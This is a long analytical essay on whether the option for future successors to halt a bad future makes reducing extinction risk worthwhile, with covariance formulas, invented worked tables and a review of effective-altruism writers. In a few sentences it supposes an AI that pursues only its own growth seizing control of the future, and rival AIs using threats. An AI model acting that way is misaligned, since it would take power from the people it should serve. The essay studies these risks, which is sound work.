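A short formula shows how much the objection depends on the link between bad futures and bad successors, though none of these works states the objection this way. For each possible future, let v be its value if nobody intervenes, with extinction counted as zero. Let L be the loss, which is −v if v is negative and zero otherwise. Let q be the chance that the successors in charge of that future would stop it if it were bad.

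Suppose that stopping a bad future brings its value up to zero and that the harm done before then is small enough to ignore. In each bad future, the option recovers the loss L with probability q, so it is worth qL on average. In good futures L is zero and there is nothing to recover. Averaged over all futures, this gives:

Option value = E[qL] = E[q]E[L] + Cov(q, L)

The product E[q]E[L], the average chance of stopping multiplied by the average loss, is what the option would be worth if the quality of successors were unrelated to the quality of the future. The covariance, Cov(q, L), corrects for any relation between them. It is positive if successors are more likely to stop futures with larger losses, and negative if they are less likely to.

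In the town with the smoke alarms, q is 1 for a house with an alarm and 0 for a house without one. The average q is 0.95 and the average loss is £119 per house, so alarms distributed at random would save about £113 per house. The actual saving is £19 per house, because the worst fires happen in houses without alarms. The covariance between q and the loss is the actual saving minus the saving under random distribution, about −£94.

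According to the objection, the covariance is strongly negative for humanity's future too, and both of its claims contribute to this. If successors who would stop a bad future seldom create one, L is usually zero when q is high. If the worst futures are controlled by people who would never stop them, then among bad futures, q also falls as L rises.

Dividing E[qL] by E[L] gives the share of the expected harm that the option prevents. This is an average of q weighted by how bad each future is, so a few extremely bad futures can matter more than many mildly bad ones. Gloor tentatively suggests that the severity of s-risks may follow a power law, in which a few huge events cause most of the harm, as may be true of wars and famines. If so, someone could be right that successors would stop most bad futures and still be badly wrong about how much suffering they would prevent.

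The covariance can make the option worthless only if successors would never stop any bad future, because q and L are never negative and any chance of stopping one bad future makes E[qL] positive. The objection therefore supports a small option value. Rozendal accepts that a little remains, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the value "fairly moderate", with a lot of uncertainty.

How small the option's value is depends on how closely the quality of successors is tied to the quality of the future, which nobody has been able to observe. These writers' agreement is not strong evidence, because they drew on one another. Rozendal introduces *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* by saying that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already made the arguments, and that Rozendal first got them from people at the EA Foundation, an effective altruism organisation. Oswald-Drummond's essay largely quotes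 Gloor, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and DiGiovanni. The case for a strongly negative covariance therefore rests on a single line of reasoning about how futures go wrong. That reasoning is plausible, since the same faults would both cause a disaster and prevent anyone from ending it, but it gives no precise figure.

### Stopping a good future by mistake

So far the formula includes only bad futures, but successors might also end a good one. Rozendal notes that a small group of ambitious people could drive humanity extinct when the future looked overwhelmingly good. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option is very unlikely to have negative value, since altruistic successors would hardly choose to end the good futures in particular.

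This disagreement is partly about what to count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count only restraint by people who believe that settling space would be wrong, whereas Rozendal's ambitious group could have any motive. If its members wanted power or revenge, it would be simpler to treat them as one of the extinction risks that humanity still faces if it survives. v would then already include their effect, since every estimate of the future's value has to allow for the chance that humanity dies out later.

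Sincere mistakes still have to be counted. Successors might adopt a disvalue-focused view that one would reject after reflection, or overestimate the suffering that settlement would cause. Let G be the value of a good future, equal to v if v is positive and zero otherwise, and let w be the chance that its successors would stop it by mistake. The option is then worth:

Net option value = E[qL] − E[wG]

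Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a good reason to expect w to be smaller than q. People who know more than we do, and who are trying to do what is right, should stop bad futures more often than good ones. But the option could still do more harm than good, because even rare mistakes can lose a lot of value. If the expected value of the good futures is ten times the expected harm of the bad ones, losing 2 per cent of the good outweighs preventing 15 per cent of the harm.

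How bad a mistake is also depends on one's moral view. On a strongly disvalue-focused view, happiness counts for little, so G is small for every future and wrongly stopping a happy civilisation loses almost nothing. On an upside-focused view, G may be astronomical, and a civilisation with too many scruples becomes a serious danger. Someone unsure between the two should therefore expect most of the option's benefits if the disvalue-focused view is right and most of its harms if it is wrong.

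Restraint requires near-unanimity, which makes a bad future difficult to stop. But this would at least make mistaken restraint hard to carry out, because many people in a good future would have excellent reasons to refuse to stay at home.

A reader of Oswald-Drummond's essay raised the broader worry that keeping options open also creates "option disvalue", such as the chance that humanity loses control and brings about the worst case. This is a reasonable objection to option value in the wider sense, but it does not reduce the value of being able to stop. E[v] already includes the harm of the worst case, since that is one of the futures survival makes possible, and the option can only reduce that harm.

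### Why a positive option value does not settle the matter

An option can have value without being worth keeping. *Option value*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, explains that economists use the term for more than one quantity. If someone delays an irreversible decision, quasi-option value is what she gains from being able to learn more before making it. This value can be positive even when she would do better to decide at once. Real option value is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now, so she should wait if it is positive.

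The option value in the debate about extinction is closer to quasi-option value, because it compares survival with the option to stop to survival without it. The example of the homeowner with the walnut tree shows the difference. Suppose the surveyor has only a 20 per cent chance of turning up. The chance to learn about the roots is then worth a fifth of £5,940, or £1,188. But keeping the tree for good has an expected value of −£2,000, so keeping it for now with this option still has an expected value of −£812. She should fell the tree today, even though the option has a positive value.

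Compared with extinction, survival is worth E[v] + E[qL] − E[wG]. The objection makes the middle term small, but whether survival is good depends on all three. If E[v] is large and positive, survival is very probably worth securing even if the option is worthless. If E[v] is large and negative, a small option cannot make up for it. The size of the option determines whether survival is better than extinction only for someone who thinks the future would be slightly bad on average without it. Defenders usually address the argument to a broader group. Oswald-Drummond says explicitly that the objection is not a reason to consider increasing the risk of extinction.

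Part of the objection gives some support to optimism. If wise and capable successors seldom create bad futures, then a higher chance of such successors also raises E[v]. Their wisdom does good mostly by making the future better from the start, and only occasionally by ending a bad one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz remark that option value is not a separate kind of value, and that a perfect estimate of the future's expected value would already include it. Someone who is hopeful about the future because she expects wise successors to avoid disasters has therefore already counted most of the benefit of their wisdom, and would count it twice if she added the full value of their option to stop.

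## How much the option is worth in a worked example

In a footnote to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate their objection with a numerical example. A person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that after reflection she would hold a disvalue-focused view, and a 50 per cent chance that she would hold a "balanced view", which also values creating good things. She also thinks her successors are equally likely to be indifferent or good. Good successors share her reflected preferences exactly, so they will discover which moral view she would have reached and act on it.

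If the two doubts are unrelated, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 per cent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give each combination an invented value for a future in which successors settle space, with zero as the value of a future without settlement.

| | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 (0 with the option) |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

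The option changes only one of these numbers. If the disvalue-focused view is right by her standard, good successors will realise this and stay on Earth, so −10 becomes 0. If the balanced view is right, they will settle space and create something worth 100. Indifferent successors settle space in either case.

The numbers are invented, but their pattern fits what Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect of the future. Indifferent successors would use very few resources to deliberately produce what she would hate, so on most moral views the value of their futures is much closer to zero than the value of good futures, as with −5 and 100 here. A disvalue-focused view gives far more weight to the suffering these successors cause as a side effect, which is why it assigns −100.

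### Adding up the four cases

Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not add up their table, and none of the calculations on it here are theirs. Since the four cases are equally likely, the expected value of survival is their average:

Without the option: (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75

With the option: (−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −1.25

The option is therefore worth 2.5. A perfect stopping option would turn all three negative numbers into zeros and be worth (100 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 28.75. The actual option prevents about 9 per cent of the expected harm, and the expected value of survival is still slightly worse than that of extinction.

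The example is only meant to show where the option helps, and its negative result is not Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own estimate of the future. They think space settlement by humanity's descendants is good in expectation on most moral views concerned with welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

The option helps so little partly because good successors would have little harm to prevent. If she were certain that her successors would be good, survival would be worth (−10 + 100) / 2 = 45 without the option and 50 with it. If she were certain that they would be indifferent, survival would be worth −52.5 either way. Replacing indifferent successors with good ones thus adds 97.5 to the value of survival even without the option, and the option adds another 5.

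The −10 is also slightly artificial, because it is the value of a settlement that good successors with a disvalue-focused view would never carry out. Someone who thought carefully about such successors when she first estimated the value of the future would have used 0 instead and started from −1.25, with no option value left to add.

### The same chance of stopping in every future

Half of the successors in the example would stop a bad future, but this doesn't by itself mean that the option halves the expected harm. If it did, the option would be worth 14.375, half of 28.75. Survival would then be worth −3.75 + 14.375 = 10.625, and she would have a clear reason to want humanity to survive.

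This would be correct if the chance of stopping were 50 per cent in every future, whoever controlled it. For example, a machine that nobody could influence might toss a fair coin and stop a bad future if it came up heads. The machine would reduce the expected loss in the worst case from 100 to 50. That case has a probability of one in four, so the reduction would be worth 12.5. The other two bad cases would add less than 2 in total.

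In the example, the average chance of stopping is the same as with the coin, but it is 100 per cent under good successors and zero under indifferent ones. The covariance between the chance of stopping and the loss is 2.5 − 14.375 = −11.875, so the link between them removes more than four-fifths of what the option would otherwise be worth. This makes survival slightly worse than extinction, when it would otherwise be worth securing.

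A person can therefore be right that her successors have a 50% chance of being wise enough to stop a bad future, and still overestimate the option's value by a factor of almost six.

### Who would change their mind

A small option matters only to people who are already close to undecided. If p is the chance of good successors and the two moral views remain equally likely, the expected value of survival without the option is (195p − 105) / 2, which is zero when p is 53.8 per cent. With the option, it is (205p − 105) / 2, which is zero when p is 51.2 per cent. The option therefore changes the answer only for someone whose estimate of p falls between these two figures, a range of less than three percentage points.

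The result is much the same for moral uncertainty. If good and indifferent successors are equally likely, survival without the option is exactly as good as extinction when her credence in the disvalue-focused view is 46.3 per cent. The option raises this break-even credence to 48.7 per cent, and the coin raises it to about 64 per cent.

Gloor was objecting to the claim that the option makes survival a priority even for someone with 20 per cent credence or less in an upside-focused view. The balanced view is not quite upside-focused, but it can stand in for such a view here. With 20 per cent credence in the balanced view and 80 per cent in the disvalue-focused one, survival is worth −34.5 without the option and −30.5 with it. A perfect stopping option would raise that to 10, so the claim would be right if the option were perfect, but it is badly wrong for the option in the example.

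### A more valuable option, but the same future

Good successors might do much more harm than the example assumes, for instance if they settled space before noticing a serious mistake. Suppose the −10 were −60. Survival without the option would then be worth (−100 − 60 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −16.25. The option would replace −60 with zero, so it would be worth 15, six times as much as before, and would prevent about 36 per cent of the expected harm instead of 9 per cent.

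But survival with the option would still be worth −1.25. The option replaces the loss with zero however large the loss would have been, so the result depends only on the other three numbers. A larger loss makes the option worth more, because it makes the future without the option worse. Once she has the option, though, no figure in that part of the table, even −1,000, could change whether she should prefer survival to extinction.

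The same thing can happen to the homeowner with the walnut tree. If harmful roots would cost her £20,000 instead of £10,000, keeping the tree for good would have an expected value of −£8,000. Waiting for the surveyor would still be worth £3,940 if another month of damage still cost £100. The chance to fell the tree later would be worth £11,940 instead of £5,940, but she would be no better off.

For this reason, a large option value is not in itself good news about the future. A person who started from −3.75 and then learned that the option was worth 15 should not add the two and conclude that survival was worth 11.25 if the option value was larger because good successors could do more harm than she had thought. In that case, she would also have to lower her starting figure to −16.25.

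### Successors who are neither perfect nor indifferent

Real successors would probably lie somewhere between the two kinds in the example. Even mostly indifferent successors might care enough to stop an especially terrible future, and this possibility makes a considerable difference. If they had a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, and the same chance of stopping the milder bad future in the table, the value of the option would rise by 0.05 × (100 + 5) / 4, or about 1.31. Survival would then be worth about 0.06, slightly better than extinction.

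The worst outcome is ten times as large a loss as the −10, so a 5 per cent chance of preventing it is worth half as much as preventing the −10 for certain. The argument that the option is worth little therefore depends heavily on indifferent successors being almost completely unwilling to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define these successors as having preferences "completely orthogonal" to one's own, which rules out even the slight concern that would give a 5 per cent chance. This is reasonable for an AI that wants only paperclips, but less obviously right for a merely selfish human society, where a few members might care a great deal and sometimes persuade the others.

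The good successors are just as idealised, because they never make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly conclude that they should stay on Earth in one in ten of the futures where the balanced view is right. They lose 100 each time, and this part of the table has a probability of one in four, so the expected loss is 2.5. That exactly cancels the value of the option, even if the same successors never fail to stop a bad future.

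One of these changes raises the option's value and the other lowers it, and it is hard to say which is more realistic. Both involve fairly small probabilities, but either would change the value by half or more. The example doesn't establish how large the option's value is, because the probabilities and losses were chosen to illustrate a point. It does show that a defence of a large option value requires some chance of stopping in the cases with the heaviest losses, and that making good successors even more reliable would not help.

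### Comparing one moral view with another

Averaging across the rows of the table is also a problem, because it assumes that one unit of value on the disvalue-focused view equals one unit on the balanced view. If someone who holds the disvalue-focused view doubled all her numbers, she would still rank every future in the same order and make the same choices. Nothing in her view determines whether the worst case should be −100 or −200 beside the balanced view's 100.

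Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic value comparison, the problem of comparing amounts of value between moral theories. Rozendal discusses it for totalism, on which the value of a population is the sum of the well-being in it, and asymmetric views, on which bad things count for more than good ones. According to Rozendal, uncertainty between these views makes it hard to assess the expected moral value of even a single possible future. Learning every fact about that future would not remove the difficulty.

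In the example, the choice of units can easily determine whether survival with the option has positive or negative value. Doubling the numbers in the disvalue-focused row makes it worth (−200 + 0 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −26.25, while halving them makes it worth 11.25. The option itself is worth 5 when the numbers are doubled and 1.25 when they are halved.

The share of the expected harm that the option prevents is much more stable. It is 8.7 per cent in the original table, 8.9 per cent with the doubled numbers and 8.3 per cent with the halved ones. Nearly all the harm is in the disvalue-focused row, and changing the units doesn't affect the ratio of −100 to −10 in that row. So someone who doesn't know how to compare the two moral views can still learn from the example that the option leaves most of the harm in place, though not whether survival is better than extinction.

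Even the share depends on that ratio, though. It would be about 36 per cent with −60 in place of −10 .

### An option value of 0.07

Besides the invented table, Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a figure from a model of their argument. In arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07 when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. They report this in a single sentence and don't give the shape of the distribution or the chance that successors would stop a bad future.

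The figure means little without something to compare it with. One natural comparison is with a perfect stopping option on a future whose value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. An interval from −0.9 to 0.9 therefore implies a standard deviation σ of 0.9 / 1.645, or about 0.547. A perfect option would then be worth:

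E[max(V, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.547 × 0.399 ≈ 0.22

This comparison is not in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article. It would make their option worth about a third of a perfect one, well above the 9 per cent in the footnote example. The result does not depend much on using a bell curve. If every value between −1 and 1 were equally likely, the 90 per cent interval would be the same and a perfect option would be worth 0.25.

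A perfect stopping option resembles a call option in finance, which is the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the asset is then worth more than that price, and can otherwise let the option expire. *The option value of civilization*, by the forum user technicalities (2019), links to a letter by a writer called CK, who suggested thinking about the moral worth of the future in this way. CK assumed that there are more ways for things to be good than bad, and distinguished the value of an option from the value of the asset itself.

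As in finance, an option is worth more when the asset's value is more uncertain, so 0.07 has no meaning apart from the interval. If the interval ran from −1.8 to 1.8, the perfect option on a normal distribution would be worth 0.44 instead of 0.22. But successors may not act like traders, who normally use a call option whenever it is profitable, regardless of why the price moved. Successors may be unwilling to use theirs for the same reason that the future is bad.

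The figure of 0.07 also gives very little information about which futures successors would stop. On the normal distribution, three quite different kinds of successor would all give the same result:

- Successors might have a 32 per cent chance of stopping each bad future, however bad it was.
- They might stop every bad future with a loss of less than about 0.48, and none that was worse. They would then stop about 62 per cent of bad futures.
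- They might stop only the worst 13 per cent of bad futures and let all the others continue.

For someone who mainly fears the most extreme suffering, it matters enormously whether successors always stop the worst futures or never do. The objection to the option value argument predicts, roughly, that successors will stop only the milder futures. But an option value of 0.07 is equally consistent with the opposite pattern, so the figure alone does not support that prediction.

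### When the average may not exist

A 90 per cent interval also leaves out the most extreme tenth of possible futures, which could matter more than all the rest. The Cauchy distribution looks somewhat like a bell curve, but its much heavier tails make extreme values far more likely. A Cauchy distribution centred on zero can have the same 90 per cent interval as the normal distribution, from −0.9 to 0.9. The loss that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exceeded is about 1.7 on the normal distribution and about 45 on the Cauchy.

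The tails are so heavy that the expected loss and expected gain are both infinite. Subtracting one from the other gives no answer, so the distribution has no expected value. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. If so, on moral views that count everyone equally, add up value and rank risky choices only by their expected value, no real choice would ever be better than any other. Wilkinson treats this absurd consequence as a serious problem for those views.

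Quite ordinary assumptions about survival can also produce infinite averages. A comment on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, describes a future in which the risk of extinction in each period never falls below some minimum. Suppose the risk is a constant r per century. Humanity would then last about 1/r centuries on average, which is 100 if r is 1 per cent and 10,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that nobody knows r, and that every value between zero and 1 per cent is equally likely. Humanity is certain to die out eventually, but its average lifespan is infinite, because lifespan grows fast enough as r approaches zero to offset the low probability of such small values. If each century is equally good, the expected value of survival is also infinite.

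None of this shows that the value of the future is infinite or undefined. One could reject these distributions, put a limit on how good or bad a future can be, or use a different rule for choosing under risk. But calculations like those in the footnote example compare a finite option value with a finite expected value of the future, so they only make sense if one of these responses succeeds.

If none of them succeeds, making the option somewhat better does not help. Suppose the value of the future follows the Cauchy distribution and successors have a 99 per cent chance of stopping any bad future. The remaining 1 per cent of the expected harm is still infinite, so survival still has no expected value to compare with zero. The remaining expected harm would be finite only if the successors' chance of stopping a bad future approached certainty as its losses grew, and the objection gives reason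 to expect the opposite.

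## What value the option keeps

Even if these averages exist, the option has value only in futures where successors are good enough to use it and something is still badly wrong. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Gloor, and Rozendal all accept that some futures are like this, but they have different ones in mind, some more promising than others.

### Doubts that successors can settle

Suppose Ruth and Tom both think the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Ruth trusts her successors. She expects them to settle space with kind intentions and take Earth's plants and animals with them, but she doesn't know how much an insect's suffering matters.

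Whether a future is good can depend on how animals' welfare is weighted. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation much like today's spreads to other planets, along with farmed and wild animals. The future came out good when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number. If a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect, one person counts for as much as a million insects on the first method, but only a thousand on the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, and changing those could also reverse the result. Successors who had studied animal minds for centuries might know which method was closer to the truth, and could stay on Earth if it was the second.

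Tom has made up his mind about insects. He thinks the future will be good if kind people control it, and terrible if power falls to a company or an AI that pursues only its own growth. He considers the two outcomes equally likely.

For both Ruth and Tom, survival without the option is worth (10 − 10) / 2 = 0, and a perfect stopping option would be worth 5. Ruth's option is worth the full 5 if her successors find the answer, because they would then replace every −10 with 0. Tom's option is worth nothing, because nobody in control of the future he fears would want to stop.

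Brauner and Grosse-Holz call doubts like Ruth's moral and doubts like Tom's empirical, or about facts. But some doubts about facts are more like Ruth's. Whether an insect can suffer is at least partly a question of fact, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the option to be worth more if successors will understand the world much better than people do now. The important difference is that Ruth is unsure about something her successors can investigate, whereas Tom is unsure about the successors themselves.

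In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, a Sentience Institute essay, Anthis (2022) calls the option value argument intuitive but mistaken, partly because it is circular. People who doubt that extinction is worth preventing mainly doubt that humanity will use its options well, so a defender can't answer them by assuming that it will. This is a good objection to anyone who tries to reassure Tom, but it has much less force against Ruth, who never doubted how her successors would behave. Anthis allows a related exception for someone who is optimistic about people but pessimistic about the future because she thinks aliens or evolution will cause most of the harm.

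Ruth still needs her successors to find the answer. Rozendal doubts that anyone will settle the main questions of population ethics soon. The field has many impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no theory can meet all of several conditions, even though each seems right on its own. As a result, every known theory for comparing populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable. More time won't make the conditions consistent. It might help people decide which condition to give up, but they might not all choose the same one.

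Ruth's moral question may also matter most in Tom's bad future. *The expected value of the long term future* notes that those who suffer are less likely than others to have options. One reader of that paper considered where to draw the line between a life worth living and one that isn't. If successors are altruistic, things should go well wherever the line is. But if they are selfish, and a lot has to go right before a life is worth living, most powerless beings will probably have bad lives. So if Ruth thinks there is a reasonable chance of selfish successors, much of the harm she fears will happen in futures where nobody cares about the answer to her question.

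### After a long reflection

Gloor thinks people overrate the argument, but accepts that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important. In Gloor's view, option value cannot make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views, though it becomes highly relevant as that credence grows. Gloor makes three brief points to support the claim that option value adds this importance.

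Some risk would remain even after long reflection. Suppose that wise people with a disvalue-focused view have made a paradise on Earth and are considering whether to spread it through the galaxy. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this would go wrong and cause suffering worth −1,000, the risk has an expected value of −10. They may think the extra happiness doesn't make up for it. This is one way to arrive at the −10 that Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave to good successors in their table. These people could use the option even if nothing terrible were happening, because they would be turning down a risk.

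Gloor agrees that a small paradise may be preferable on a strongly downside-focused view, but suspects it would be unstable. To prevent harmful competition and changes in values for millions of years, people might need technology so advanced that they might as well make their paradise astronomically large.

Good successors could also be in danger from others. Gloor describes a future in which an AI with humane values competes with AIs that have different goals. A rival might threaten to do something terrible by human standards unless the humane AI gives up its resources. The threat would be pointless against an AI that didn't care, so the civilisation is in danger because its values are good. This is an exception to the rule that good successors have little to fear, and the aliens that Anthis mentions could be another. The option would help a little, since successors who stay on Earth would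 meet fewer rivals. But they would have to use it before the first encounter, and it wouldn't protect them from rivals already on Earth.

Gloor also points out that successors will know more about the world, and that new discoveries could change how people think about the risks. Gloor's examples are infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinite amounts of good and bad, and anthropics, which studies what people can infer from their own existence as observers. Successors might conclude that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a greater danger than causing it.

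This possibility matters even to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that space contains a great deal of suffering that settlers could relieve, which would make settlement worth 5. Otherwise, settlement only adds suffering and is worth −2. If successors settle whatever the facts are, survival is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. If they find out first and settle only where they can help, it is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. The option is worth the difference, 1.6, and it makes survival better than extinction for someone who usually isn't persuaded by the option value argument. The 20 per cent is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess at the chance that further insight would show that the universe is already full of things that matter morally. The other numbers are invented.

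New discoveries could also count against settlement, but this doesn't make the option worth less. People who reason well can act on what they learn or carry on as before, so on average they lose nothing by knowing more. But Rozendal notes that even extremely valuable information can be not worth much effort to look for if the search will probably fail. There may also be several discoveries to make, each reversing the conclusion people drew from the one before, and successors would have no way to know whether they had made the last one.

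If reflection would lead someone to an upside-focused view, the same arguments would probably persuade many other people, who would then create more of what they value. Gloor suggests that if many people adopt upside-focused views, the future will be more valuable by the standard of those views than it looks to someone still undecided. The same should be true of disvalue-focused views, because people who adopted them would take more care to prevent suffering.

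The table by Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumes that good successors always reach the moral view that the person would have reached herself. Suppose instead that they are just as kind and thoughtful, but their conclusion is independent of hers. Half the time they adopt the disvalue-focused view and stay on Earth, and half the time they adopt the balanced view and settle space. If the disvalue-focused view is right by her standard, the result is worth −5 on average, and if the balanced view is right, it is worth 50. Even if she were certain of having good successors, survival would be worth only (−5 + 50) / 2 = 22.5. It would be worth 45 if they always settled, and 50 if they always agreed with her. Their freedom to stay on Earth would therefore reduce the value of survival by 22.5 instead of increasing it by 5.

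More generally, if c is the chance that successors reach her view, survival is worth 55c − 5, which is more than 45 only if c is above 91 per cent. The threshold is this high because she loses 100 when they wrongly give up a good settlement, but only 10 when they go ahead with a bad one. If she lost 60 instead of 10 from a bad settlement, the threshold would fall to 62.5 per cent.

So moral uncertainty alone doesn't create option value, even when successors are well-meaning. The person also needs some reason to think that her successors' reflection will lead them to the conclusions she would have reached through her own. She would have been better off trusting them if it did, but might have preferred them to have no choice if it didn't.

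### Kind people who are wrong

Rozendal allows for two "fringe cases" in which the option to end civilisation would be useful. In one, a wise and powerful humanity has good reason to think the future would be better without it, and can act on that conclusion. In the other, a small group of altruists could end humanity without risking an even worse outcome.

In either case, they would also need to face a problem that they couldn't solve by reforming their civilisation instead. A threat from a stronger rival might qualify, but most kinds of cruelty and neglect would not.

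The small group is more of a danger than a safeguard, because its members would be deciding for everyone else with no one to correct them. As with settling space, a single group could act against the wishes of all the others, so a fatal mistake would become more likely as more groups gained the power to cause extinction. A civilisation that left this decision to small groups would probably prevent far more good futures than bad ones.

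A more ordinary possibility is that successors are decent people who have made a serious mistake and would correct it if they noticed. For example, they might love nature and take forests to thousands of new planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people who want to conserve ecosystems don't want animals to suffer. But many small animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die painfully. If these short lives are bad on the whole, the settlers would be causing enormous suffering without wanting to.

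Decent successors would still need time to discover this. Suppose that each century they have a 2 per cent chance of recognising the mistake and a 1 per cent chance of making it permanent, for instance by sending out spacecraft that they can't recall. They then have about a two in three chance of recognising it in time. If the chance of making it permanent is 10 per cent a century, their chance of recognising it in time falls to about one in six. The result depends on the ratio between the two chances each century, so halving the chance of a permanent mistake helps about as much as doubling the speed of moral discovery.

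How much this adds depends on how common such successors are. Suppose they control 20 per cent of futures and would do harm worth 50 in each, while indifferent successors control another 30 per cent and would do harm worth 100 in each. The expected harm is 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. If the decent successors have a two in three chance of recognising their mistake in time, the option prevents about 6.7 of this harm, or 17 per cent. If the chance is one in six, it prevents about 1.7, or 4 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why decent people who can still change their minds are probably the best remaining source of option value, because they are good enough to stop and the harm they could do is large.

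Ignoring or avoiding moral arguments could keep people from changing their minds. So could committing their resources irreversibly to one purpose, according to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Decent people might make such a commitment too, if they were so sure of their cause that they thought of later doubts as temptations.

Other arrangements would give them longer. Forethought suggests that major treaties, particularly those on space resources and the rights of digital beings, could require countries to reauthorise them periodically. A mistaken policy would then lapse without fresh support, so its critics would not always need to win a majority to overturn it. Gloor similarly argues that if people build AI systems they can still correct, they have more time to spot a flaw before it does lasting harm.

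The second objection from Anthis is that civilisation has no easy "off switch". People can't reduce the risk of extinction in the 2020s and then raise it again in the 2030s if they learn from further research that they should. The problem would be far worse once they had sent out von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. Anthis is right that ending civilisation would be hard, but the settlers with the forests only need to stop sending out forests and deal with the ones they have planted. That is much easier while people control the ships, but it may be impossible once the probes are copying themselves.

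### Changing course without stopping

If the settlers discovered how much the animals in their forests suffered, they probably wouldn't abandon the planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see a lot of room for compromise between people who want to preserve ecosystems and people who want to reduce wild animal suffering, because neither group objects to the other's goal in itself. With enough technology, settlers might be able to keep the forests and remove much of the suffering.

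This is option value in the wider sense, the value of being able to change course later in any way. Ruth's successors might likewise settle space and leave the insects behind. If this turned her −10 into 10, survival would be worth 10 to her, compared with 5 if they could only stay on Earth. The value is higher because they could make a bad future good, rather than just keep it from being worse than extinction.

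The difference is greatest when the future is already fairly good. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and decent successors would reach 10 if they never learned anything new. The option to stop is worth nothing to them, because 10 is better than extinction, but learning could gain them up to 90. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If he is right, decent successors would benefit far more from being able to improve their civilisation than from being able to end it.

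It is less clear how much of this improvement would follow from survival alone. Forethought discusses Bostrom's suggestion that many civilisations that are good enough will gradually approach the best path. On this view, a society that had achieved 1 per cent of the value open to it might go on to achieve 90 per cent. Preventing extinction would then secure most of the wider option value as well, at least in futures where civilisation had become good enough.

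Forethought doubts that societies would converge in this way. Very rich people might spend nearly all their extra wealth on what they believed was right, and still use it to build endless temples to their god. They might also go on competing with each other. If a million people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all, even though any one of them would have no further use for money once far enough ahead. And different groups might settle different parts of space. If only one group used its share well, the future could be anywhere between nearly worthless and nearly perfect, depending on the size of that share.

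Preventing extinction can make improvement harder. Forethought gives the example of a world in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society less diverse and more authoritarian, and so reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all later times. If civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without this government and 95 with it. Anyone who cared about option value only as a reason to avoid extinction would still choose the government, although it would leave later people with a worse future and less freedom to improve it.

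A reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asked Oswald-Drummond to put the word "extinction" in the title, because people might otherwise remember the essay as a case against keeping options open in general, or come to think of preventing extinction as the main way to keep options open. The reader was right that the essay's objection is much narrower. It gives a reason to doubt that the people in charge of the worst futures would use the option, but no reason to doubt the value of putting better people in charge or giving good people more time.

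Oswald-Drummond had considered a version of the argument about lock-in rather than extinction, in which people today only have to prevent bad forms of lock-in, and later people will then be able to work together to prevent s-risks. Another reader thought that preventing undesirable lock-ins was good whatever one expected of the future. Oswald-Drummond mostly agreed, but replied that a lock-in might be bad and still prevent something worse. A permanent ban on space settlement could be such a lock-in, since it would deprive good successors of a wonderful future but also restrain bad ones.

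In the wider sense, whether options are worth keeping open depends even more on who will have them. *The expected value of the long term future* argues that if our descendants are selfish and gain from the suffering of powerless beings, we may not want them to have options at all. We have broader reasons to want civilisation to continue if they are altruistic.

Anthis concedes that a civilisation can be alive in more ways than it can be extinct, so anyone who wants to keep a wide range of futures possible has a reason to prevent extinction. But a wide range is useful only if somebody is likely to choose well from it. One could instead value humanity's ability to solve problems for its own sake, regardless of its effect on welfare. That would also be a reason to prevent extinction, but it would be separate from option value, which depends on what people do with their options.

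### Counting the improvement once

The wider option value may be very large, but it is easy to count twice. *Option value, an introductory guide* compares what an investment is worth with and without the ability to wait and learn, so option value should be added only to an estimate that leaves learning out. For humanity, that estimate would be the value of a future in which nobody changed their plans for a million years, whatever they discovered. Hardly anyone assumes such a future when estimating what survival is worth.

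Suppose someone values a good future at 100, with 60 of that coming from improvements people will make as they learn. If she then adds 60 because survival keeps open the option to improve, she gets 160 and has counted the same improvements twice. This is another reason Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave the wider option value out of their discussion of deference. They say other parts of their estimate already account for people's ability to learn and adapt.

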